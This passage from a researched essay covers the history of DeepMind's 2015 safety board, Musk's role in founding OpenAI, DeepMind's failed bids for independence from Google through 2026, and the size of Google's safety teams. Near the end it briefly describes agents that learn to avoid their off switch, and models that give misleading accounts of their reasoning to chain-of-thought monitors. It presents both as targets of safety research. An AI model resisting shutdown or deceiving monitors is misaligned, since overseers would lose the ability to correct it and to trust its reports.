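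It is also unclear how independent the board was supposed to be. Metz and colleagues call it independent, and Tallinn called it neutral. But an article quoted by 9to5Google describes Hassabis setting up the board "inside Google", and in 2016 he called it "an internal board". One of Hodson's sources said that all three DeepMind founders sat on it. If so, the board might have protected DeepMind from Google, but it would have been a poor check on DeepMind itself.

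In Mallaby's account, Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to pressure Google into agreeing to the board, though the reviewer concludes that he lacked the political skill for the role he wanted. Suleyman was concerned less with a machine takeover than with other ethics and safety issues. At an event in London in 2015, he said that existential risk, the danger that AI wipes out or permanently cripples humanity, had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". He expected AI to remain a tool that people control, like a washing machine or a tractor, and thought it "preposterous" to spend time on robot rights.

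Hassabis seems to have worried more about superintelligence. Over lunch at SpaceX's rocket factory, he told Musk that a colony on Mars would be no refuge if superintelligent machines followed people there. So although the founders agreed that they needed a board, they may not have agreed on its purpose.

### August 14, 2015

The board met for the first time on August 14, 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale and about a month after Page called Musk a "specieist" in Napa Valley. Metz and colleagues reconstructed the meeting with help from three people familiar with it. The members gathered at SpaceX, in a conference room outside Musk's office. Google sent Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, its chairman. Reid Hoffman, an investor who had worked with Musk at PayPal, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, also attended. Musk hosted the meeting, but he no longer had a stake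 in DeepMind because Google had bought out all the investors.

DeepMind's founders told the board that they were pushing ahead with the technology and knew it carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned that AI could cause a surge in disinformation, and he expected it to replace countless jobs, after which the public would accuse Google of stealing people's livelihoods. He argued that Google would have to share its wealth through a universal basic income.

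Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page agreed with Schmidt, arguing that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. The reporters write that the Google executives were plainly not prepared to give away their fortunes.

This is the only substantive exchange the reporters describe from the meeting, and it has little to do with digital successors. Page's position was common among economists and businesspeople, many of whom point out that earlier machines also eventually created new kinds of work. It fits a general pattern of optimism, since someone who expects AI to turn out well for workers may expect it to turn out well in other ways too. The reporters don't mention Page saying anything that day about humans losing control of AI.

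Isaacson's version is shorter and more hostile. He calls the board a "safety council" and says Page agreed to create it with Musk as a member. He names Page, Hassabis, Schmidt and Hoffman among those who came, leaves out Brin, and does not describe the discussion. Musk concluded that the council was basically bullshit. The passage follows Musk's thoughts so closely that he was probably its main source. Neither Isaacson nor the Times reporters mention any decision or vote by the members.

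Mallaby is more sympathetic to Hassabis than Isaacson is, and more interested in what the guests did next. In Isaacson's account, Musk went to the meeting hoping for real oversight and found a sham. In the passages the review quotes from Mallaby, DeepMind invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith and told them its plans, which they then exploited to "double-cross" Hassabis by backing OpenAI, a competitor.

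The dates make Isaacson's sequence of events hard to accept. He puts the meeting before Musk's conversation with President Obama in May 2015, and says Musk began holding his own dinners on AI safety because the board had disappointed him. The Times reporters, citing several people, give an exact day in August. If they are right, Musk had been looking for another way to counter Google well before the board met.

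### Musk, Hoffman and OpenAI

Musk's emails support this. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to him on May 25, 2015, that people would probably develop AI regardless, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. A month later Altman sent a fuller plan for a laboratory governed by a small group that would include Musk. Musk answered "Agree on all" on June 24, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. That was more than seven weeks before the SpaceX meeting, and also before the Napa Valley party.

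The meeting therefore didn't give Musk the idea for OpenAI. At most it strengthened his resolve by persuading him that nobody outside Google would restrain DeepMind. He also sat on DeepMind's safety board while he was helping to plan a rival laboratory, and Hassabis's later anger suggests that he didn't tell the others about the plan.

Hoffman's position is less clear, because there is no similar email to show that he had committed himself by August. When OpenAI became public that December, Fortune (2015) named him with Musk among the people who had started it, and he was one of the donors who together pledged $1 billion. Mallaby's claim that the two men used what they had heard is also hard to test. Musk had followed DeepMind as an investor since 2012, and OpenAI's most valuable early acquisition was Ilya Sutskever, whom it hired away from Google. Hearing about DeepMind's plans may have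 made OpenAI's founders feel more urgency without giving them any technical secret.

Hassabis had another reason to be upset. Mallaby writes that Hassabis had hoped to manage the dangers of powerful AI by gathering the best scientists into a single team, rather like the Manhattan Project, so that nobody would have to cut corners in a race. OpenAI's founding ended that hope. Musk and Hoffman were both rich and worried about AI, and putting them on the safety board might have helped keep them on DeepMind's side, but within four months it had failed to do so.

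Musk had motives for founding OpenAI besides his objection to Page's opinions about digital minds. He also distrusted Hassabis and called him an evil genius, citing *Evil Genius*, a computer game Hassabis had once worked on. Mallaby told Persuasion that the early conversations between Musk and Altman were all about being safer than DeepMind, which he called "a competitive safety thing". Musk had also lost DeepMind to Google in a contest he badly wanted to win. The Times reporters mention both his anger at that loss and his conviction that Page's optimism was wrong, but it is difficult to say how much each mattered.

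OpenAI's planners did consider the weakness of DeepMind's board. On November 20, 2015, Altman proposed that OpenAI's own board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. An email published by OpenAI shows that he wanted to put this rule in the bylaws and refer to it in researchers' employment contracts. The board would have had a definite power over specific decisions, even before AGI arrived. However, it was no more independent than DeepMind's, since its first three members were to be Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would choose two outsiders later.

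### The names that Google wouldn't give

Google and DeepMind kept the board's membership secret before the meeting and for years afterwards. In 2015 Suleyman wouldn't tell Mizroch who the members were, how Google chose them or what powers they had, although he promised to make the information public "in due course". He said Google was assembling academics, economists, philosophers and lawyers to work on ethics, but had only three or four focused on it at the time.

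When Mizroch asked the reason for the secrecy, Suleyman replied, "That's what I said to Larry", and added that he completely agreed with the criticism. He also said that "fundamentally we remain a corporation". The exchange is one of the few pieces of evidence from the time about Page's part in the matter. It suggests that Suleyman wanted more openness, raised the question with Page, and didn't get what he wanted. But Suleyman didn't say how Page had answered, and his comment about corporations points to ordinary business caution.

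Google could have been more open about the safety board. In 2014 it set up an expert panel on the European "right to be forgotten", under which people can ask search engines to remove links about them. It named that panel's members and opened the meetings to the public. Lucid.AI, a much smaller AI company in Texas, named the six people on its ethics board. The need to discuss unreleased research may explain why a board would meet in private, but it doesn't explain why Google couldn't name the members.

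In January 2016, five months after the meeting at SpaceX, a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis whether he would reveal more about the board. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he said. He said its purpose for now was to educate its members, and that nothing major enough to announce had happened. By then Musk and Hoffman had publicly launched a competitor. If the board never met again, as both Isaacson and the Times reporters say, Hassabis's answer was misleading, though he may still have hoped to revive the board with other members.

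A year later, DeepMind's spokesperson told the newspaper that it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI and that getting them up to speed took a lot of time. The company still wouldn't say who was on the board or whether it had met. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made the danger of AI widely known, defended the delay. He argued that a board for long-term problems should be set up well rather than quickly, and said he couldn't think of another small company that had persuaded a large buyer to agree to such a mechanism. His defence was reasonable if people were still setting up the board, but it would not excuse a company that had let its board lapse and allowed the public to think otherwise.

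Five years after the sale, Hodson's sources still described the Ethics Board as functioning. They may have meant that the contract remained in force and the founders still held their seats, which could be true even if the board never met. Outsiders had no way to tell whether it was meeting.

### Why there was no second meeting

The quarrel between Page and Musk isn't a very good explanation. The two men were probably uncomfortable in the same room a month after their argument, but both came to the meeting. Even a complete break would only have been a reason to replace Musk, and Google had many technologists and philosophers to choose from.

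Conflicts of interest explain more. Once OpenAI existed, Google could hardly go on showing DeepMind's plans to Musk and Hoffman, so the board could not continue in its original form after December 2015. Page, Brin and Schmidt also had conflicts, because they were supposed to help oversee a company that their own company owned, and Brin had invested in Tesla, which Musk ran. DeepMind's founders were to judge their own work. Of the people named in the accounts, only Ord had no obvious business interest in the outcome. But these conflicts don't explain why Google and DeepMind didn't start again with better members.

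The board probably met only once because it lacked defined powers. If Hodson's source described the contract correctly, the board had nothing to decide until AGI arrived, and no report mentions a duty to meet on any schedule. No product waited for its approval. Google's executives could therefore let it lapse without appearing to refuse anything, and DeepMind's founders had little to enforce. The founders also sought a different remedy, legal independence from Google.

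DeepMind ran into the same problem with a public panel it set up in 2016 to review its work with British hospitals. It planned for the panel to meet four times a year, and Suleyman said the members would be unpaid and free to speak publicly. Hodson reports that one member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more about window-dressing than oversight. According to people familiar with the event, Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director, meaning a board member from outside the management. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, said it had delivered "more radical governance" than Bracken expected. If Bracken's account is right, Suleyman was reluctant to give real power to outsiders judging his own project, although he had fought for a safety board at Google.

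Google remained willing to discuss AI ethics in forums that couldn't overrule it. *Google to talk AI ethics with top minds in the industry* (Android Authority, November 2015) reported that Google planned to gather experts in New York in early 2016. DeepMind then helped found the Partnership on AI with Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, and Suleyman said the group would complement the safety board, not replace it.

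Page's views about digital minds may still have played a part. He was the most powerful person on the board, he didn't share the alarm of its most worried members, and he could easily have revived it. A chief executive who feared losing control of AI would have had a strong reason to do so. But Page had accepted a condition that Zuckerberg refused, and by Isaacson's account he let his fiercest critic join. It is hard to see why a man who objected in principle to human control over digital minds would have agreed to that, unless he thought the promise would get him DeepMind while requiring little of Google. It did require little in 2014, when DeepMind's best-known software played Atari games and there was no AGI for the board to govern.

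## DeepMind's attempts to win independence from Google, 2015 to 2026

After the safety board's only meeting, in August 2015, DeepMind's founders spent years trying to change who owned and governed their company. Mallaby calls this secret effort Project Mario. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the plans said the founders wanted the change because they didn't think a single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. A structure that met this objection would have taken final authority over AGI away from Google's shareholders, and therefore from Page.

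To stop a determined owner from deciding what happens to an AGI, somebody outside the parent company needs the legal power to refuse. Most kinds of independence would not have given anyone that power. A laboratory can choose its own research and still belong entirely to its parent, and even if it is a legally separate company, the parent can still pick its directors.

### A separate company that Alphabet owned

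The founders got some separation when Page reorganised Google in October 2015. Google and DeepMind became two of several companies under a new parent, Alphabet. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, Hassabis said the freedom to pursue general AI had been part of the agreement when Google bought DeepMind. Alphabet expected its other small companies to build businesses of their own, but Hassabis said this was never DeepMind's job.

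The new structure kept DeepMind's researchers at a distance from Google's product managers, but not from Page. He ran Alphabet, DeepMind's only shareholder, and Hodson describes him as the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. The structure would have done little to reassure anyone worried about Page's attitude to AGI.

DeepMind also had an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement with Google, which Hodson revealed in The Economist's magazine 1843 in 2019. The agreement gave an Ethics Board control of any future AGI and was meant to prevent Google from unilaterally taking DeepMind's intellectual property. On paper, this was an unusual concession, because a company can normally do what it likes with the inventions of a subsidiary it wholly owns.

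But a subsidiary can't easily enforce a contract against its parent, because the parent can replace the directors who would decide whether to sue. The agreement would have been much stronger if an outsider could enforce it, but Hodson doesn't say that anyone could. The difficulty of enforcing it may be why the founders wanted a new legal structure when they already had a contract.

Hassabis had bargaining power that didn't depend on lawyers. Many of DeepMind's employees felt more loyal to him than to Alphabet, and Hodson points out that Google would rather keep them at DeepMind than lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's scientific successes also brought Alphabet good publicity when critics were accusing Google of invading people's privacy and spreading fake news. But a source close to DeepMind told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with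 all their money from the sale. Hassabis's shares were probably worth about £100 million, so leaving before then would have been expensive for him.

Google's takeover of DeepMind Health showed that DeepMind's separate status gave it little protection. Suleyman had set up the division in 2016 to build software that would warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. He promised then that nobody would ever link patients' data to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google created its own health division and merged DeepMind Health into it. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice, and Hodson thinks DeepMind itself had little warning. DeepMind said that everyone had agreed the merger made sense, and that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent.

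Page was Alphabet's chief executive at the time. The takeover had nothing to do with AGI, so it didn't breach the review agreement as Hodson describes it. But a promise about DeepMind's separation from Google had lasted less than three years, and Hodson asked whether Google would eventually apply the same reasoning to DeepMind's main research.

### The structures they proposed

*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out and a non-profit legal structure among the options DeepMind's leaders proposed. Each legal form normally divides control differently, though negotiators can adapt any of them.

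| Structure | Who would control AGI | Who would choose the directors | What Alphabet would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate company within Alphabet, as DeepMind was from 2015 | Alphabet, subject to the review agreement | Alphabet | All the shares and any profits |
| Partial spin-out | Whoever held most of the votes | Alphabet and the new shareholders, according to their votes | A stake, with its portion of the profits |
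| Non-profit or similar form | The organisation's own board | Its members or existing directors, under its founding rules | Only what a contract gave it, such as a licence to use the technology |

In a partial spin-out, Alphabet would have sold or given away some of its shares in DeepMind. If it had kept 51 percent of the votes, it could still have chosen every director under ordinary voting rules. If it had kept far fewer, the other owners would probably have been investors who wanted a return, and they might have been just as impatient as Alphabet to sell whatever DeepMind invented.

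A non-profit would have addressed the founders' objection more fully. Non-profits can earn money and pay good salaries, but they can't distribute profits to owners, and they usually have no shareholders. As a non-profit, DeepMind could have licensed its ordinary technology to Google while its own board decided what to do with an AGI, without a vote by Google's shareholders.

However, somebody would have had to fund DeepMind, which lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff, and £477 million in 2019. A £1 billion donation would have covered about two years of losses at the 2019 rate. DeepMind also needed enormous computing power, which Hassabis told Patel was an important reason for joining Google. A non-profit board with the legal right to refuse Google might still have been afraid to, because Google could have stopped supplying money and computers.

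The founders' argument also left open who would control the non-profit's board. If the founders had dominated it, control of AGI would have passed from Page to Hassabis and his colleagues. People who trusted Hassabis more than Page would have called that an improvement, but it wouldn't have been the broad control the founders' reasoning seemed to require.

### Where Page and Pichai stood

Page did a good deal to protect DeepMind. He kept it outside Google for as long as he ran Alphabet, although DeepMind's losses grew. Hodson calls him a sympathiser at the highest level, at a time when AI researchers were privately wondering whether Ruth Porat, Alphabet's thrifty chief financial officer, would cut DeepMind back. Hassabis also gave Page some credit, telling Patel that Page and Brin had set Google up to let many different projects grow, and that he had chosen Google partly because it understood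 ambitious research with no immediate use.

The independence talks also remained open while Page was in charge. He stepped down as chief executive in December 2019, and Google ended the talks about sixteen months later, when Pichai ran both Google and Alphabet. If Page had strongly objected, he could have ended them years earlier.

But he could also have agreed to it. He ran Alphabet for more than four years after its creation, and he and Brin controlled the company's votes, yet DeepMind never got an independent legal structure. He still had influence after he stepped down, because he remained a director and a controlling shareholder. Neither Singh nor The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* mentions him trying to rescue the plan in 2021.

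Page also faced a serious legal obstacle, unrelated to his beliefs. He and Brin held most of the votes in Alphabet but only a small part of its shares, so most of DeepMind's value belonged to other shareholders. Shareholders can sue directors who give away a company's property, and Alphabet's lawyers would have had good reason to worry about handing the laboratory to a non-profit. A chief executive who sincerely wanted DeepMind to be independent might have let the talks drag on because he couldn't find a lawful and affordable way to release it.

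In Tegmark's account of the Napa Valley argument, one of Page's main worries was that excessive fear of AI would delay digital life. Someone with that worry would want independence to protect DeepMind from managers who demanded quick profits, but would have much less reason to want a board that could halt its work. Page gave DeepMind unusual freedom to do research and never gave outsiders a working veto over AGI. That record fits this motive quite well, but it fits an enthusiastic owner who liked basic research and had to answer to shareholders just as well.

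Pichai's position is easier to interpret, because his decisions can be explained without any opinion about digital successors. As Google's chief executive he needed AI for products such as search, and in December 2019 he also became responsible for DeepMind, which lost £477 million that year. The talks ended while he was in charge, and he later brought DeepMind into Google.

The founders lost one of their advocates before the talks ended. *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) reported that Suleyman, who had pressed hardest for the safety board in 2014, went on leave in August 2019 after controversy over some of his projects. DeepMind said he was taking time out after ten hectic years. Hassabis later told the staff how the negotiations had ended.

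### The refusal in 2021

He did so on a video call in late April 2021. According to The Verge, Google had told DeepMind that a non-profit's structure didn't make sense when Google had put so much money into the company. Singh gives the same reason for the refusal of a partial spin-out.

The explanation is believable, because few companies would finance a laboratory for seven years and then give up their claim to what it produced. But it doesn't fully address the founders' concern, which was about AGI in particular. Google could perhaps have kept DeepMind's ordinary inventions and accepted outside control of AGI alone, which was roughly the aim of the review agreement. However, if DeepMind succeeded, AGI would be worth far more than its other inventions, so even this narrower concession could have cost Google most of its return.

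A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had discussed different structures within Alphabet to find the best way to support its research, and that it still had operational autonomy. This confirmed that the talks took place, but the Journal's sources gave a different reason for them, describing an attempt to prevent one company from controlling AGI.

Some of Google's rivals accepted constraints that Google refused. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and when it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it left the non-profit's board in charge. Anthropic later gave a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to elect a majority of its directors. Google therefore can't say that no serious AI company would accept such limits. But those companies told investors about the limits before taking most of their money. Google would have had to impose them on shareholders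 who already owned DeepMind outright, which is much harder for any chief executive to propose.

Hassabis told his staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The Verge identifies it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. Because the council could review current work, it was in one respect an improvement on the 2014 board, which apparently had no power until AGI existed. Executives also know what the company is building and have the authority to stop it.

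But they are badly placed to resolve the conflict the founders cared about most, which arises when a system is both dangerous and very profitable. People whose careers depend on Google's success would then have to decide against its financial interest. The council couldn't put AGI outside the control of a single company, because it consisted mainly of Google managers. It is unclear what happened to the old Ethics Board, and The Verge notes that the Journal's report did not mention its status.

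### The merger with Google Brain

DeepMind lost its separate place within Alphabet in April 2023, when Pichai combined it with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind, a division of Google. The merger came five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and *Playing catch up in A.I* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes it as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind.

When Patel asked Hassabis how he had reacted to Pichai's decision, Hassabis said it hadn't happened like that. He said the heads of the groups had discussed it with Pichai and agreed that AI was now mature enough for products, that it required huge resources, and that the two laboratories were duplicating some work. He thought running a division of Google was much like running an Alphabet company, since DeepMind's technology was already in many Google products. He also said his team kept "some latitude" in how it worked.

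Hassabis had just accepted a bigger job from Pichai, so he had every reason to describe the merger warmly. But although he had failed to get AGI out of Google's control, the merger did give him more say over how Google developed it. He had run one of Google's two laboratories and now ran both. Google later moved the team behind the Gemini app under him too, as it announced in *The AI opportunity*.

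That position began to weaken in 2025. Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, also became Google's chief AI architect and a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* adds that he would move from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. One of Hassabis's most important managers could therefore reach the chief executive without going through him.

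### Trust or formal powers

Hassabis has come to believe that trust and influence inside Google do more for safety than governance structures. His experience gives him some reason to think so. The safety board met once, and years of negotiation over legal forms produced nothing. Meanwhile, he rose to the top of Google's AI work, where he could take part in decisions about real systems.

Other arguments also support this view. Lawyers have to write rules before anyone knows what a dangerous system will look like, but a trusted colleague can object to something they did not foresee. He may also hear about a problem sooner than an outside inspector would, because engineers speak more freely to him.

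In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The directors had roughly the kind of authority that DeepMind's founders had wanted, but they couldn't enforce their decision against the staff and investors. They arguably explained it poorly, and a better-prepared board might have prevailed. Still, formal power seems of little use to people whom nobody inside the company trusts.

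Critics answer that influence lasts only as long as the people in charge are willing to listen. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a July 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the Pentagon's use of Google's AI as its example. It argues that Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen, and calls the outcome "a cautionary tale".

This is a strong objection, whatever one thinks of military AI. Hassabis may have argued against the contract and lost, or he may have changed his mind since 2014. Either way, relying on his influence didn't protect anyone who had counted on the original promise. A binding rule enforced by someone outside Google could have worked in both cases. Outsiders can also read a contract or a list of directors, but they can't check how much influence an executive has and must take his word for what he prevented in private.

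Hassabis does support some formal oversight. In July 2026 he proposed an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The LessWrong essay compares his plan to FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers in the United States. A board that could stop only DeepMind might let OpenAI get to AGI first, but a rule for every company wouldn't put Google at a disadvantage. The watchdog doesn't exist yet, so much still depends on who has influence inside Google.

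### The reorganisation of August 5, 2026

Three weeks after publishing that proposal, Hassabis gave up daily management of Google DeepMind to become its chairman. As senior vice president, Kavukcuoglu took over Gemini's development, the most advanced research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. Nobody now holds the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind.

Pichai told staff in a memo, printed in full in The Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*, that he and Hassabis had long been discussing this job. Hassabis would give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI and advise the teams on models and research. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* adds that he would work closely with Pichai on AGI strategy and remain in London. A Google spokesperson said he would have few direct reports,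 according to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*.

The title of chairman can be misleading because Google DeepMind is a division whose head answers to Pichai, whereas the chairman of an independent company leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) notes that the division had not previously had a chairman separate from its management. The memo describes Hassabis's role in the division's work as advising and mentions no power to block a release or overrule Kavukcuoglu.

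Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, interviewed three current DeepMind engineers and one former employee, all anonymously. The engineers said that power was moving from London to Mountain View and that Google was partly absorbing DeepMind. One called the reorganisation a "small step" that continued a trend, and said many colleagues were upset by Hassabis's exit and by the loss of some of their separation from Alphabet. Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

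Google denied that power was shifting to California. Its spokesperson told Nolan that much of DeepMind's leadership would stay in London with Hassabis, and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind in its early years and started its deep learning team.

Both sides may be describing the same facts. Most of the changes the four people pointed to are on record, though four people can't speak for a laboratory with thousands of employees, and they were talking to a reporter at an unhappy time. The new head works in California and lacks his predecessor's title, a founder's public standing, and the loyalty that Hodson thought gave Hassabis power over Alphabet. As DeepMind's owner, Google can withdraw its assurance of research autonomy. DeepMind's spokesperson gave a similar assurance of operational autonomy in 2021, two years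 before the merger.

The timing has an ordinary explanation, since Gemini's flagship model was late and Google wanted to catch up with its rivals. One of the engineers told Nolan that Google usually responds to poor performance with a big reorganisation. Some staff also found Hassabis a distant leader, so his departure from daily management wasn't purely a loss to them. Nothing in Pichai's memo or Nolan's interviews suggests that Page was involved.

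The change still mattered for Hassabis's theory of safety. He had accepted a place inside Google because he believed influence was worth more than formal control, and then he gave up the managerial authority that gave him much of that influence. As an adviser who isn't responsible for shipping products, he may have more time to think about AGI and more freedom to give unwelcome advice, but Pichai can ignore that advice without breaking any rule.

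Hassabis had seen some value in DeepMind's distance from California. In April 2026 he said that the people who make AI shouldn't all come from "20 square miles of the U.S." (Fortune, 2026). In May, some of his London colleagues began campaigning for a trade union as another way to gain a say. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. A union can bargain with an employer and embarrass it, but it would not normally gain control of the company's technology.

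### Jeff Dean's departure

Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day after 27 years. A DeepMind safety researcher had tried to enlist him against the Pentagon contract. Dean founded Discovery Loop with three other well-known Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company aims to automate research in machine learning and, later, in other sciences. Dean said that working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

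Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. This is a weaker safeguard than the non-profit form DeepMind's founders wanted, because shareholders still elect the directors. Engadget describes Discovery Loop's goal as AI models that improve themselves with little or no human help, a kind of work that worries many safety researchers.

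Alphabet is nevertheless a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power. Google has also announced plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to Engadget, with $30 billion of it depending on performance targets. So Google's leaders are willing to pay for advanced AI research that they don't fully control, which makes it less likely that they turned DeepMind down in 2021 out of hostility to independent laboratories in general. Google gets shares in Anthropic and Discovery Loop and gains them as customers for its computers, whereas letting DeepMind become a non-profit would have meant giving up a company it already owned.

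## Google's safety and ethics staff, 2016 to 2026

Hassabis's preference for influence over formal powers makes sense only if Google employs people who understand the dangers of AI and its executives listen to them. Those people are hard to count because AI companies use the word "safety" for several different jobs.

| Work | What it tries to prevent | Who has done it at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | A model that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, or that they can't stop | AGI Safety and Alignment team |
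| Dangerous-capability testing | Severe harm from a model that could, for example, help someone make a weapon or break into computers | Frontier Safety, with many other teams |
| Ethics and fairness | Bias, invasions of privacy and other harms from existing systems | Ethical AI team, later part of a larger responsible AI group |
| Product trust and safety | Harmful or abusive output in products that people use now | Gemini Safety, and Google's trust and safety staff |

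Only alignment research and dangerous-capability testing have much to do with loss of control. In August 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its testers had so far concentrated on misuse by people. Someone who would welcome digital successors would still not want Gemini to help a customer write a suicide note, so a large product safety staff is no evidence about a leader's attitude to successors.

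### The early alignment groups

Both of Google's laboratories had people working on alignment by 2016, when Page ran Alphabet. At Google Brain, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with colleagues there and elsewhere. The paper turned vague worries about AI into research problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase to finish sooner. Amodei left for OpenAI the same year, and in 2021 he and Olah helped found Anthropic.

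DeepMind's effort lasted longer. DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016, according to a February 2025 Google DeepMind hiring post. That year, DeepMind researcher Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford published a paper on "safely interruptible" agents. A system that learns from rewards may learn to avoid its off switch, because being switched off reduces its reward. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to remove that incentive from some kinds of systems. Their paper came out less than a year after Page reportedly argued in Napa Valley that people should let digital minds be free. A company he led was paying for this research, though he may never have heard of the paper.

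Two teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, later did this work. In a hiring post, DeepMind said the Scalable Alignment team planned to help humans supervise models, for example by letting one AI cross-examine another. Both teams became part of the current AGI Safety and Alignment team. Rohin Shah leads it, and in 2025 DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was its executive sponsor.

Some critics suspect that AI companies employ safety researchers mainly to look responsible. Shah answers that DeepMind's founders were interested in AGI safety in 2010, when being associated with it could only hurt their prospects. This is good evidence that Hassabis and Legg were sincere, but weaker evidence about Google, which bought DeepMind after they had formed that interest. Google did keep paying for the safety team and let it grow.

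### How large the team is

The last published figure for the team's size is from August 2024. In reply to a question under that month's update, a member wrote that any number between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. The count included people who worked on alignment and Frontier Safety, but not those who worked on present-day safety or on making models resist attacks.

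The team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in the first part of 2024, so it had nearly doubled in about 20 months. At the start of 2023 it had perhaps 16 to 26 people. The writer acknowledged that the boundaries used for the growth figures were arbitrary but expected other boundaries to give similar growth.

The laboratory was growing as well. *Google DeepMind* (Woo, 2025), an organisation chart last updated in September 2025, lists 5,600 employees, up from 2,500 two years earlier. The March version of the chart (The Information, 2025) has the same numbers, so they probably describe early 2023 and early 2025. That is growth of about 50 percent a year, almost exactly the safety team's rate. Part of the laboratory's growth probably came from absorbing Google Brain and the Gemini app's staff, so the match is only weak evidence, but it suggests that the safety team's share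 of the laboratory's staff stayed roughly the same.

If the laboratory grew steadily between the two dates, it had about 4,500 people in August 2024. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 4,013 employees in March 2026. Revelio, a data vendor, may be missing people who describe their employer simply as Google.

| Size of the laboratory | Share if the team had 30 people | Share if it had 50 |
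|---|---|---|
| 5,600 (The Information) | 0.5 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 4,500 (interpolated for August 2024) | 0.7 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 4,013 (Revelio Labs) | 0.7 percent | 1.2 percent |

The share in 2024 was therefore about one percent, and possibly half that. Nobody outside Google can give a reliable figure for 2026. If, hypothetically, the team had doubled to 60 to 100 people while the laboratory stayed at 5,600, its share would be 1.1 to 1.8 percent.

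Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Frontier Safety, once largely their own team's job, now involves a huge number of teams across Google, though they give no headcount. Counting only their team would miss this expansion, but including everyone who contributed would mean classing an engineer who spent a week on a test as a safety researcher.

In early 2025 Shah wrote that the team's biggest bottleneck by far was people, and that a shortage of computing power wasn't holding back any of its projects. He guessed that a modest percentage increase in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same increase in computing power. Safety researchers at OpenAI, by contrast, complained that their company gave them too little computing power. Google, one of the richest companies in the world, could have offered more jobs, but according to the post there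 would probably be no other public hiring round that year.

In an interview recorded in December 2025, Shah told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, that his team was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI. He added that other Google teams were also recruiting for relevant work, including security engineers to help contain misbehaving AI systems. Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the team was hiring for several roles across all its research areas.

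The laboratory as a whole was having more trouble keeping its researchers. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports that the laboratory hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. These figures don't separate out safety staff. At least one safety researcher, Alex Turner, left that summer over Google's contract with the Pentagon, and many former members of the safety team now work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere.

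### What its researchers do

Much of the team's current work directly addresses loss of control. Modern AI models write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question, and the team studies whether a monitor that reads this "chain of thought" would catch a model planning something harmful. A model can give a misleading account of how it solved an easy problem, but Shah and Farquhar argue that it can't easily leave out the steps for a hard problem, because it needs to write them down to solve it. The team tested this argument experimentally, and it has worked with Google's security staff to build monitors into AI agents that Google uses internally.

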